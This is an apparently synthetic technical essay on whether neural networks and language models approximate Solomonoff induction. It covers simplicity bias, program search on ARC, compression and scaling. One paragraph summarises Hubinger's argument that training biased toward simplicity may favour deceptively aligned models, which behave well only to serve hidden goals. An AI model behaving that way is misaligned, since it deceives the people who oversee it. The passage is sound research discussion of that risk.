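Experiments on small problems suggest that networks favour simple functions in roughly the way the theory requires. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to 0 or 1. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so if all functions were equally likely, complex ones would have nearly all the probability, and fitting the training examples would reveal almost nothing about the outputs for other inputs. They found that the networks' bias towards simple functions exactly offsets this growth. If there were about $2^k$ functions of complexity k, each would have a prior probability of about $2^{-k}$, so every level of complexity would start with about the same total probability.

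This resembles M's prior, but *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that a preference for simplicity helps with structured data and probably hurts with more random data. What counts as simple also depends on the network. The program for multiplying permutations is short, but a transformer without enough depth can't learn it, however strong its bias towards short programs. Results on Boolean functions also may not carry over to transformers that predict text.

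Mingard and colleagues used their estimated prior and Bayes' rule to accurately predict which functions networks would learn when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. This suggests that the probability that training produces a given function is roughly its posterior probability. But each training run produces only one function, while the predictor in Bushnaq's bound averages over all of them. Using a single function raises the expected loss, as does using a single sampled reasoning text.

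Gradient descent also takes small steps from a single starting point, so the result may depend on the order of the data and on what the network learned early in training. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the order of the observations. Despite both differences, the finished network can still average when it makes predictions. A single setting of the weights can implement the mixture ξ over explanations of the text in its window, and log loss rewards it for doing so. Young and Witbrock's hypothesis about prediction could therefore be roughly right, with a different mixture in place of M, even if their hypothesis about gradient descent is wrong.

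One could instead put the preference for simplicity into the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) considers objectives that measure description length, the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data using the model. Under such an objective, adding a million 16-bit weights is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the data than the weights take to describe, which is 16 million if they can't be compressed. The paper proves that some description-length objectives for transformers are asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the resource limits rise, minimising such an objective compresses any dataset as well as possible, up to an additive constant.

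That would be close to Solomonoff's ideal, although the minimum is a single short description rather than an average over many. But the theorem concerns a scaling family and assumes that the minimum can be found. According to the paper, these objectives may be hard to optimise.

### A cut-off or a discount

A transformer has a limited amount of time for each prediction, and this limit is a cut-off, as in a bounded mixture. A speed prior might seem a better comparison than M because it takes computation time into account, but it discounts slower computations gradually. In a 96-layer model, a computation that needs 5 layers takes exactly as long as one that needs 90, and one that needs 200 is impossible.

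The rest of the comparison is inferred from how these systems work, and no experiment cited here has tested it. Transformers could indirectly give less weight to computations that need more layers, because each layer has its own parameters. If a computation needs one more layer, and locating that layer's parameters accurately enough takes 1,000 bits, the computation's weight in Bushnaq's mixture falls by a factor of $2^{1000}$, a far larger reduction than a speed prior would make. But a layer that a computation doesn't need must leave the result intact, which may also take bits to specify, so a shallow computation doesn't necessarily take many fewer bits overall. A looped transformer reuses the same parameters, so it doesn't need bits to specify new ones for each step.

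In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that a bias towards simplicity in training favours models that behave well only because this serves some other goal of theirs. A bias towards fast computation works against such models, since they have to do extra work to decide how to behave. But Hubinger stresses that researchers understand the biases of training poorly, so he considers both a scenario in which the outcome depends heavily on the path that training takes and one in which it doesn't. Every forward pass of a given model takes the same time, so a bias towards speed can't come from running time alone. It would have to come from something like the extra information needed to specify more layers.

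Chain of thought makes running time variable, and developers can penalise long reasoning during training. Suppose they subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token and, as is common in reinforcement learning, also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the standard version of this method, the best possible model multiplies each text's earlier probability by an exponential function of the text's reward, so every extra token reduces the probability by the same factor.

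This penalty discounts longer texts exponentially. If it halves a text's probability for every 1,000 tokens, it reduces the probability of an 11,000-token text about 1,000 times more than that of a 1,000-token text. A speed prior would reduce it only 11 times more. To get a discount of 1/t, developers would have to make the penalty proportional to the logarithm of the length, with the right constant. A hard limit on the number of tokens is another cut-off.

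A speed prior also lowers the weight of an explanation only once, whereas a penalty on reasoning tokens applies to every answer. If a program takes 1,000 steps per symbol, the speed prior adds about 30 bits to the total loss over a million symbols, after which the predictor can rely on the program as much as the data justify. Under a token penalty, if the penalty for a computation exceeds the reward it brings each time, training will teach the model to skip it, however strongly the data support the explanation.

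## Can a language model that writes programs approximate a sum over all programs?

A language model can write programs that might have produced the data and have an interpreter run them, rather than making every prediction with its own layers. The system keeps the programs that reproduce the data, runs them further, and averages their predictions or takes a vote. M does this with every possible program. Trying them all soon becomes impossible, but a model that has learned from human code can concentrate on the plausible ones. How closely the result approximates M depends on which programs the model proposes and how the system weights them.

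### Weights for sampled programs

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, starts from a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Suppose a model that has seen the data x proposes program p with probability q(p|x). Each sampled program then gets the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{\text{prior}(p)\times\text{likelihood}(x \mid p)}{q(p \mid x)}.$$

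The likelihood is the probability of the data under the program p. To imitate M, the prior has to be $2^{-|p|}$ and the likelihood has to be 1 if p prints x and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by q corrects for the model proposing some programs far more often than others.

Suppose two programs fit the data: A, which is 20 bits long, and B, which is 23. The model proposes A 1 per cent of the time and B 4 per cent of the time. A thousand samples then contain about 10 copies of A and 40 of B, so counting every sample equally gives B four times the weight of A. M gives A eight times the weight of B, because A is three bits shorter. Importance weighting counts each copy of A 32 times as much as each copy of B, which restores the eight-to-one ratio.

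Most systems leave this correction out. Ellis explains that he couldn't get the probability of a proposal from the strongest models available, such as GPT-4, so he removes duplicates and weights each distinct hypothesis by its prior times its likelihood. In the example, this also gives eight to one if the samples include both programs. With M's prior, the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over the distinct programs found so far is a lower bound on M(x) that rises as the model proposes more.

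The bound may stay low even after the model has found the right rule, because M sums over all the programs that implement the rule and the model may find only one of them. Different programs often implement the same rule. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, generated 89,600 different programs that transform grids and discarded more than 35,000 because they behaved like another program on a set of test grids, ignoring rotations and reflections.

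Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, keep the programs that fit every example and then pick one at random or take a majority vote, without weighting the programs by a prior. They trained the model themselves, so they could have calculated q and divided by it, but the training objective gives a good reason not to. They trained the model to minimise log loss on the correct program, given the examples. A model that did this perfectly would propose each program with its posterior probability, so an unweighted vote would already be a correct Bayesian average. Its prior would be the frequency of programs in the training problems instead of $2^{-|p|}$.

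*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) gives a vote even to programs that fit only some of the examples.

| Method | Weight |
|---|---|
| M | $2^{-\text{length}}$ for every program that prints the data |
| Importance sampling | Prior × likelihood ÷ proposal probability, for each sample |
| Ellis | Prior × likelihood, once for each distinct hypothesis |
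| Li and colleagues | 1 for each sample that fits all the examples, otherwise 0 |
| Pourcel and colleagues | The share of examples that the program gets right |

The lack of a prior matters most for programs that only store the examples. M gives such a program far less weight than a short rule. A plain vote counts the two equally, although the stored examples contain no information about new inputs.

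### The cost of finding a program

If the model proposes the right program with probability q, finding it takes about 1/q samples on average. A 60-bit program found by flipping coins takes about $2^{60}$, or $10^{18}$, tries. If a model gives it a probability of 0.001, about 1,000 are enough. (Luck still plays a part. After 1,000 samples there is a 37 per cent chance that none is right, and after 3,000 a 5 per cent chance.)

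However, a model needs much more computation to propose a program than random sampling does. A model the size of GPT-3 needs about 35 trillion operations to write a program of 100 tokens. If the search stops each random program after 1,000 steps, one proposal from the model takes as much computation as 35 billion random tries. For the 60-bit program, the model still reduces the total computation by a factor of about 30,000. For a 30-bit program, trying every program of that length takes less computation than a single proposal from the model.

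Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, connect this to Levin search, which divides its time among programs according to their length. If it uses a model's probabilities instead, it finds a program with probability m(p) and running time T after about T/m(p) steps, up to a constant factor. Let ℓ(p) be minus the base-2 logarithm of the program's probability before the model has learned from some data D, and ℓ(p|D) the same quantity afterwards. The speed-up from learning is then

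$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = \ell(p) - \ell(p \mid D).$$

The right-hand side measures the information that D provides about the solution. In the example, ℓ falls from 60 to about 10, so D provides about 50 bits and the number of tries falls by a factor of about $2^{50}$. The formula applies to prompts as well as training data, so a hint with 10 relevant bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster.

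Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this equation follows from simple algebra, given a suitable definition of search time. Their upper bound is more substantive. If the same process generates the past solutions and the new one independently, the past solutions can help only by providing information about that process. The logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most about K of the process, the length of its shortest description.

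If solutions were independent draws from M, a model would have almost nothing to learn from past ones, because M has a short description. Even with a million past solutions, the chance of saving more than 40 bits on the next one would be at most about one in a million, up to a constant factor. A learned prior helps only because solutions to real problems have more in common than independent draws from M. For example, programmers reuse subroutines, and a model can learn to give these high probability.

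Achille and Soatto also warn against running each sampled program until it stops, because the expected running time can be infinite even if every program stops. Suppose that, for every n, the chance of drawing a program that runs for $2^n$ steps is $\varepsilon 2^{-n}$, where ε is small. Each n then adds ε to the expected running time, so the total is infinite. Levin search avoids this by running the programs in parallel. Practical systems usually set a time limit.

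Their theory assumes a checker that can recognise a solution. In prediction, the interpreter can check whether a program prints the past data, but not whether its next symbol will be right. The speed-up therefore applies only to finding programs that fit the past data, and these may still predict poorly.

### English rules and Python programs

Early experiments used puzzles in which a few examples illustrate a hidden rule. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply it to a new grid.

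Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 ARC tasks in *Hypothesis Search*. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in English, condensed them into eight, and wrote eight Python programs for each of those eight. If no program reproduced the task's examples, GPT-4 had up to three rounds to revise its programs using the results of running them.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
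| GPT-4 writes the output grid directly | 17 |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without English rules | 23 |
| GPT-4 writes rules, condenses them and writes programs | 30 |
| A person selects a correct rule from GPT-4's proposals | 33 |
| People write the rules | 45 |

GPT-4 proposed a correct rule for only 49 tasks, so the search could not have solved many more than that. GPT-4 also had difficulty turning rules into code, and failed on more than half of the tasks even when people had written the rules. But running code clearly helped. With the human-written rules, GPT-4 solved 45 tasks by writing programs and only 19 by applying the rules itself.

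Ellis aimed to reproduce human judgements. In one experiment, people saw numbers such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to the same set. A language model proposed English descriptions of the set and translated them into Python to determine which numbers from 1 to 100 belonged. Ellis assumed in the likelihood that the examples were random members of the set. There are seven powers of two in this range and 50 even numbers, so the four examples favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600.

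With a prior tuned to human ratings, 50 to 100 proposals gave a close fit to people's answers. The fit was poor if the model proposed descriptions without seeing the examples. In a second experiment, about concepts such as "the largest blue shape", 100 proposals for each batch of examples explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's answers, a slightly better fit than that of a conventional search that tried about a billion hypotheses in a language designed for the task.

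A prior over Python programs fitted people's number judgements significantly worse than one over English descriptions, so people's sense of simplicity does not match program length in Python. The choice of language changes M's regret by at most a constant, but with four examples that constant can determine the answer.

### Programs and direct answers on ARC

Li and colleagues trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same synthetic puzzles, one to write Python programs and the other to write the output grid directly. On 400 ARC tasks, the program writer solved 38 per cent with 20,000 samples per task. The direct version solved 43 per cent after extra training on each task's examples. A combined system used the programs if any fitted all the examples and otherwise gave the direct answer. It solved 56.75 per cent, compared with 60.2 per cent for the average person.

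The gain came from the two copies solving different tasks. Programs did better at counting and at combining several operations, while direct answers did better at judgements such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained the models from different random starting weights. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition, also describes this pattern. The best entries that used only one method scored around 40 per cent, and all the top entries combined both methods.

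About 9 per cent of the programs that fitted every example gave the wrong answer on the test grid. Voting fixed roughly half of these cases, because most of the programs that fit are right. A small search budget reduced accuracy more than these errors did. With only 384 samples, the program-writing model's score on the 400 tasks fell from 38 to 14 per cent.

Pourcel and colleagues trained a model on its own attempts to make it more likely to sample a correct program. Their system, SOAR, samples 3,000 programs for each task, then uses another 3,000 attempts to repair the most promising ones. Failed programs are also useful for training, because each one correctly solves a different puzzle, the one defined by its outputs. Search raised the scores of open models from 1–2 per cent to 14–26 per cent, and four rounds of training added another 10 to 19 percentage points. The best system solved 52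 per cent of the public test set.

These results are for the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, ARC-AGI-2, is much harder. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a score of 26.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for a system that builds a library of programs. A system that uses the model Grok-4 and evolves instructions in English instead of Python reached 29.4 per cent. A model has to carry out the English instructions itself, which is less exact than running Python code in an interpreter.

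Reasoning models have since passed both scores with direct answers. Nguyen and Trinh report that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 42.36 per cent when ARC Prize tested it without a time limit. Their system had to finish all the hidden tasks within twelve hours on four small GPUs. After each direct answer, the model writes a Python program. If the program reproduces the examples, it can supply the second of the two answers the rules allow. This system scored 44.03 per cent, up from 26.81. But the changes also included fine-tuning, a limit on reasoning length and a better schedule, so the increase doesn't measure what the programs contributed. A larger model with a tool for checking programs scored 56.67 per cent.

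In 2026, programs mainly supplemented direct answers. The time limit partly explains this. Nguyen and Trinh's system could generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid. If a program takes 500 tokens, SOAR's 6,000 programs would need three million tokens. A single long chain of reasoning may be a better use of tokens than thousands of quick guesses, although no experiment here compares the two with the same model and number of tokens.

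### Short programs for real data

ARC's designers chose rules that people can describe. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used data that may have no such rule. They gave models 128-byte sequences from Wikipedia, human DNA and speech recordings, and asked for the shortest program that prints each sequence. They also used synthetic sequences from randomly generated programs, and trained a model called SeqCoder on a million of these programs and their outputs. The table gives the percentage of sequences for which each model's program was correct.

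| Model | Text | DNA | 8-bit audio | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 6.5 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 50.3 | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| SeqCoder, 8 billion parameters | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 92.5 |

GPT-4o's results on real data look better than they are. In a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama, Yoran and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of those for real data just wrote out the input in full. On text, GPT-4o's correct programs were almost twice as long as the output of the standard compressor gzip. Only SeqCoder produced programs shorter than gzip's output, at about 56 per cent of the length, and only on the kind of sequence it had trained on.

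GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, so current models may do much better. The test also can't show whether a model missed a short program or none exists. A few milliseconds of speech contain noise, which any program that reproduces the audio exactly has to store.

Nguyen and Trinh also found that random programs make poor training material. They generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 artificial rules to train a small model that answers ARC-AGI-2 tasks directly. No version trained on these puzzles did better than the version trained on 1,920 real tasks. Li and colleagues benefited from synthetic puzzles, but theirs were variations on solutions that people had written. This fits Achille and Soatto's bound, since examples speed up a search only if they share structure with later problems.

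### Computation outside the network

Writing programs helps mainly because the network's depth no longer limits the length of the computation. A single forward pass probably can't multiply an arbitrarily long list of permutations, but a model can write a loop of a few lines that does. A model that makes mistakes after writing out a few hundred steps can produce a program that runs for a billion steps without error. To continue the Champernowne sequence, the model only has to recognise the pattern once and write a counter. The program's memory can also grow beyond the context window.

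The interpreter also has limits. Yoran and colleagues stop any program that runs longer than five seconds and count it as a failure. Any such limit makes the system a partial version of a bounded mixture, and it will miss a sequence whose only short program is slow. But the user can raise the limit without retraining the network.

The filter has to tolerate noise in the data. Suppose a source prints 010101… but flips each symbol with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance that 1,000 symbols contain no flip is about 1 in 23,000, so a filter that requires an exact match will almost certainly reject the right program. A program that gives the expected symbol a probability of 0.99 has an average log loss of only about 81 bits over the 1,000 symbols. M includes such explanations automatically. Ellis allows for noise by assuming that each example has a small chance of being a random number, so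 one stray example doesn't eliminate a good hypothesis.

SOAR's vote also tolerates mistakes, but it gives too much weight to programs that make them. A program that gets three of four examples right has 75 per cent of the weight of one that gets all four right. If 1 per cent of examples were wrong, Bayes' rule would give it at most about 1 per cent of the weight of the program that gets all four right. Under SOAR's weighting, a hundred programs that each get half the examples right and agree on the answer can outvote 40 that get every example right.

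### Programs the model never proposes

Suppose the system collects 20,000 programs that output probabilities, gives them equal weights and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Its total regret on later data, measured against the best program in the collection, is then at most log₂ 20,000, or about 14 bits. This guarantee holds for any data, as M's bound does. But M's bound covers every computable source, while the collection may not contain any program that predicts well.

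A model is most likely to miss programs that look unlike human code. It might give a strange 60-bit program a probability of $2^{-100}$, so finding the program by sampling from the model would take about a trillion times as many tries as choosing its bits by coin flips. One remedy is to divide the search time equally between the model's proposals and a blind search. This at most doubles the time either method would need to find a program, and it eventually finds every program that finishes within the time limit. Finding the strange program would still take about $10^{18}$ tries.

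## Do more parameters and more inference compute bring models closer to universal induction?

Larger models and more sampling both make a system less likely to miss the right program. But width, depth, context window and reasoning tokens each affect a different limit, so how much closer a system gets to M depends on which of them grows.

| What grows | Limit it moves | Limit it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
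| Width | How many regularities the weights can store | Steps in sequence per token |
| Depth | Steps in sequence per token | At any fixed depth, a single pass stays within TC0 |
| Context window | How far back the model can read | With any fixed window, the model is still a finite-state machine |
| Reasoning tokens | Number of passes in sequence (polynomially many reach all of P) | Secure cryptography |
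| Parallel samples | Sampling error in an average over reasoning texts | Steps in sequence |

How adding parameters changes a transformer's limits depends on whether they add depth or width. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the depth and to the square of the width, so quadrupling it could take a six-layer model to 24 layers or double its width. Merrill and Sabharwal's fits imply that the extra layers would help far more than the extra width in computing products of permutations.

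Stored knowledge can also replace some of the search. Under Achille and Soatto's formula, a learned regularity that shortens a solution's code by one bit saves as much search time as halving the number of steps the solution takes.

### Low average loss and rare sources

Developers train language models to lower their average log loss on text. A model can come very close to the lowest possible average loss and still predict a rare source badly. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how bad those predictions can be.

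Let ξ be the ideal mixture for the training data, in which the source μ has weight $w_\mu$. Let η be the number of bits by which a model's expected total loss on a training sequence exceeds that of ξ. If the data come from μ, the model's expected regret is at most

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The logarithmic term is the usual regret from having to identify the source, and η/w is the regret that the approximation may add. Suppose μ has a weight of one in a million and η is only 0.01 bits. The ideal mixture's regret is at most 20 bits, but the bound for the model is about 16,000 bits.

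Li and Teng show that this bound is tight up to a constant factor by altering an ideal predictor. Suppose the data so far match a deterministic source, and only one training sequence in a million begins this way. From that point, the altered predictor assigns probability 1/2 to both possible values of each of the next 10,000 binary symbols. This adds about 10,000 bits to its loss on that source, but at most 0.01 bits to its average loss over the training distribution.

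If the mixture has M's weights, η/w is about $\eta\,2^{K}$, where K is the complexity of the source, so each extra bit of complexity doubles the possible damage. Making η 1,000 times smaller therefore extends the same guarantee only to sources about 10 bits more complex.

If sources occur as often in testing as in training, however, the approximation adds at most η bits to the average regret. Scores on a benchmark with the same mix of sources as the training data can therefore improve steadily even if predictions on some rare sources don't improve.

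Adding rare sources to the training data helps. If 1 per cent of training sequences come from a chosen family of sources and η is still 0.01, the average regret on that family is at most about 12 bits higher than that of the best mixture for the family. But the developer has to choose the family in advance, and Li and Teng's results for models trained on finite data cover only test sequences of the same length as the training sequences.

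### Tests on random programs

Two experiments compared models of different sizes on the output of random programs. In the first, *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks including transformers that ranged from two layers with a width of 16 to six layers with a width of 256. Larger models generally had lower total regret, but width and depth grew together, so the results don't show which of them helped. The programs could run for 1,000 steps, far more than six layers can follow one at a time, so the models probably relied on shortcuts or did well mainly on programs with simple output.

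These networks were trained on the same kind of data they were tested on, which is the favourable case in Li and Teng's theory. The test is harder for a model trained on ordinary text. A theoretical computer scientist ran such a test in a one-week course project, using several sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

The models received 10,000 binary sequences from random programs, written as digits separated by commas. The researcher kept only the probabilities for 0 and 1 and rescaled them to sum to one. All the GPT-2 models easily beat Markov models trained on another 10,000 sequences. A transformer trained on random programs did best by a small margin, with only about a tenth of the training steps that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. But larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

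The researcher described the analysis as a little rushed. Most of the sequences were short, so the total loss depended mainly on the first few symbols. The larger models had a slight edge on long sequences, perhaps because they had learned stronger priors from text, which take more data to overcome. The researcher concluded that it was still unclear whether language models approximate Solomonoff's method or do something else that works reasonably well on these sequences.

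Copying may be part of the explanation. Short random programs often print repeating patterns, and attention can find an earlier occurrence of a pattern that is too far back for a Markov model's memory. Apparently no one has published a replication with current models, so the effect of seven years of scaling on this test is unknown.

### Counting the weights

Compression offers another test, because a predictor with a lower log loss can store the same data in fewer bits. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues reported that large models trained mainly on text could also compress images and audio. But if the weights count as part of the compressed file, GPT-3 can't compress a one-gigabyte file, because its weights alone take up 350 gigabytes.

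Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large pretrained models do worse than standard compressors once the compressed size includes the model's weights. Shrinking the model doesn't necessarily help, because its predictions get worse. They trained transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, image or audio data to look for a model size that balances the size of the weights against the quality of the predictions. Even small models could handle several kinds of data, but unlike large models, they generally did poorly on kinds absent from their training. Large models usually train on much more varied data as well, so size may not explain this difference.

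A compressor can avoid storing the weights by training as it goes. It starts with an untrained network, encodes each token using the network's current probabilities, and then trains the network on that token. The decompressor starts with the same network and repeats the training on the tokens it has recovered.

*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a variant of NNCP, which works this way, is one of the top two entries in the Large Text Compression Benchmark. The other is a variant of CMIX, which combines many neural networks. A CMIX variant also leads the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia with limited computing power.

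The size of a file compressed by NNCP is essentially the network's total log loss from the first token onwards, including its loss while learning. M's guarantee limits the same quantity, so compressed size allows a fairer comparison with M than a finished model's loss does. Even so, good compression is weak evidence of universal induction. Zenil and colleagues note that a conventional compressor, such as the dictionary method LZW, can favour statistically simple strings without approximating Kolmogorov complexity.

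### Structure that a limited observer can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to separate the structure that a model can learn from the part of the data that looks random to it. They consider all programs P that can sample data and calculate probabilities within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

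Here |P| is the length of the program P, and the expectation is the average number of bits needed to store the data X using P. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy. Fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity and maximal entropy. For an observer limited to polynomial time, the same is true of a cryptographic generator's output, even though a short program produces it.

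Both quantities depend on the time limit. Suppose a million bits of data come from a simulation with simple rules. The invented numbers in the table show what can happen as the limit rises.

| Best program within the time limit | Epiplexity (bits) | Remaining bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Predicts the patterns that tend to form | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
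| Runs the simulation | 300 | 0 | 300 |

More time never increases the total, but it can make epiplexity rise and then fall. Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life as an example, in which a few simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes. An observer that can't simulate every step can still learn which shapes appear and how they move, but describing these patterns takes a longer program than the rules do.

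Greater scale can therefore lower a model's loss in two ways. The model may store more regularities in its weights, or it may become able to run the short program that generated the data. M gives a large weight only to the short program, so loss can fall steadily while the model learns more patterns and never finds the rule that generates them.

No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls at a constant rate from 4 to 2 bits per token over a billion tokens and then stays there, the area is a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, regardless of the size of the weights. A more rigorous method measures how much a student network learns from a teacher network. It usually gives a lower figure, but the two estimates correlate well.

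Epiplexity typically grows with the size of the dataset. But Finzi and colleagues stress that it measures how much structure a model extracts, and doesn't guarantee that this structure will help on any particular new task.

### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use extra inference compute to generate longer chains of reasoning or more samples. Parallel samples take less compute per token, because each token in a long chain attends to more earlier ones. On some problems, though, no practical number of samples can make up for chains that are too short.

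The theorem by Mirtaheri and colleagues on connected points rules out voting over chains of constant length, provided that TC0 doesn't contain L. To study longer chains, they use a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point already reached. The task is again to decide which of two targets a starting point connects to. The route to the right target passes through d junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l, and the search can't tell them apart without following them.

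The shortest route has dl steps. With 100 junctions, a single chain about 2.7 times that length finds the right target at least 99.6 per cent of the time. A chain of exactly dl steps is right at most 50.024 per cent of the time. To be right two times out of three, a majority vote would need at least 800,000 such chains, and this number grows exponentially with d. However, Mirtaheri and colleagues prove this exponential gap only for the simplified model, and their reasons for applying it to transformers are heuristic.

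They also trained four-layer transformers on graphs of this kind, with dead ends added. On the largest graphs, models trained on complete searches, including the wrong turns, always found a valid route. Models trained only on shortest routes never found one when they always chose the most probable token. When sampled, these models behaved as if they were guessing at each junction, which would succeed once in 768 attempts on these graphs. If a checker can recognise a valid route, about 530 samples would give an even chance of finding one.

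Three language models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly a thousand reasoning tokens to do better than chance. Voting across additional samples barely helped when the chains were shorter than that, but became useful once they were long enough. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that the best balance between longer chains and more samples may differ from problem to problem.

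Reinforcement learning also lengthened one model's reasoning. After four rounds of training on its own successful attempts, the model produced valid routes on smaller graphs 92 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent.

Sampling reasoning texts in parallel and averaging their predictions reduces the noise in a predictor's output. This helps if enough of the texts contain the right computation. If all of them stop too early, the average is only a more precise estimate of a poor prediction. Prediction also offers no solution that can be checked directly, so a rare successful text can be identified only by how well it predicted the earlier data.

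### Does scaling lead towards M?

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) argues that scaling could bring models closer to universal induction. According to the paper, next-token training on diverse tasks teaches a model to infer from its context which task produced the data, and this amounts to algorithmic compression. On this view, larger networks and richer data would add more programs to the mixture that the model approximates.

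*Understanding is Compression* (2024) claims that large models can bypass Solomonoff's uncomputable prior, M, because a fully trained model converges to the best possible predictor. But that predictor is M only if the training data came from M.

A preference for short programs might also come from the training objective. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) claims that penalizing the size of the weights gives asymptotically optimal compression. The result assumes that training finds the best possible weights and that the penalty has the right strength for the task. It also concerns only the ratio between the achieved code length and the best one, so the difference between them can grow without limit as long as it becomes a negligible fraction of the total, whereas M's regret stays bounded.

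No fixed model can match M on every computable source, so convergence could only mean that a series of ever larger models, trained on ever more varied data, gets closer to M. Minimizing log loss barely rewards learning a source that rarely occurs in training. If one-way functions exist, no efficient model can predict every efficient source, however large its training set. The evidence so far supports convergence towards the mixture of sources in the training data, and the GPT-2 experiment gives little sign that larger text models also move towards M.

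Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the question because their scores combine the effects of stored knowledge, reasoning length and memory. Changing only the harness shifted GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 30 points. A better test would use programs of known length and running time and vary one property at a time.

One could test how well models predict the outputs of programs that are equally long but resemble human code to different degrees. M's bound is the same for all of them, but a mixture learned from text should do much worse on the programs least like human code. If scaling brings models closer to M, this gap should shrink as they grow. A gap of a few dozen bits or less would mean little, since the choice of universal machine could account for it.

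Transformers differ more sharply from M in how running time affects them. M's bound stays the same if a program of the same length takes a thousand times as many steps per symbol. A transformer should start to fail at some number of steps, and this threshold should rise with depth or reasoning tokens but hardly at all with width. Testers could also extend each sequence to see whether total regret levels off, as it does for M, or keeps growing.

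Li and Teng's theorem is a reason to report the worst results as well as the average. A random sample of 10,000 programs, as in the GPT-2 experiment, has about a 1 per cent chance of including a particular source with a weight of one in a million, so testers would have to choose such sources deliberately.
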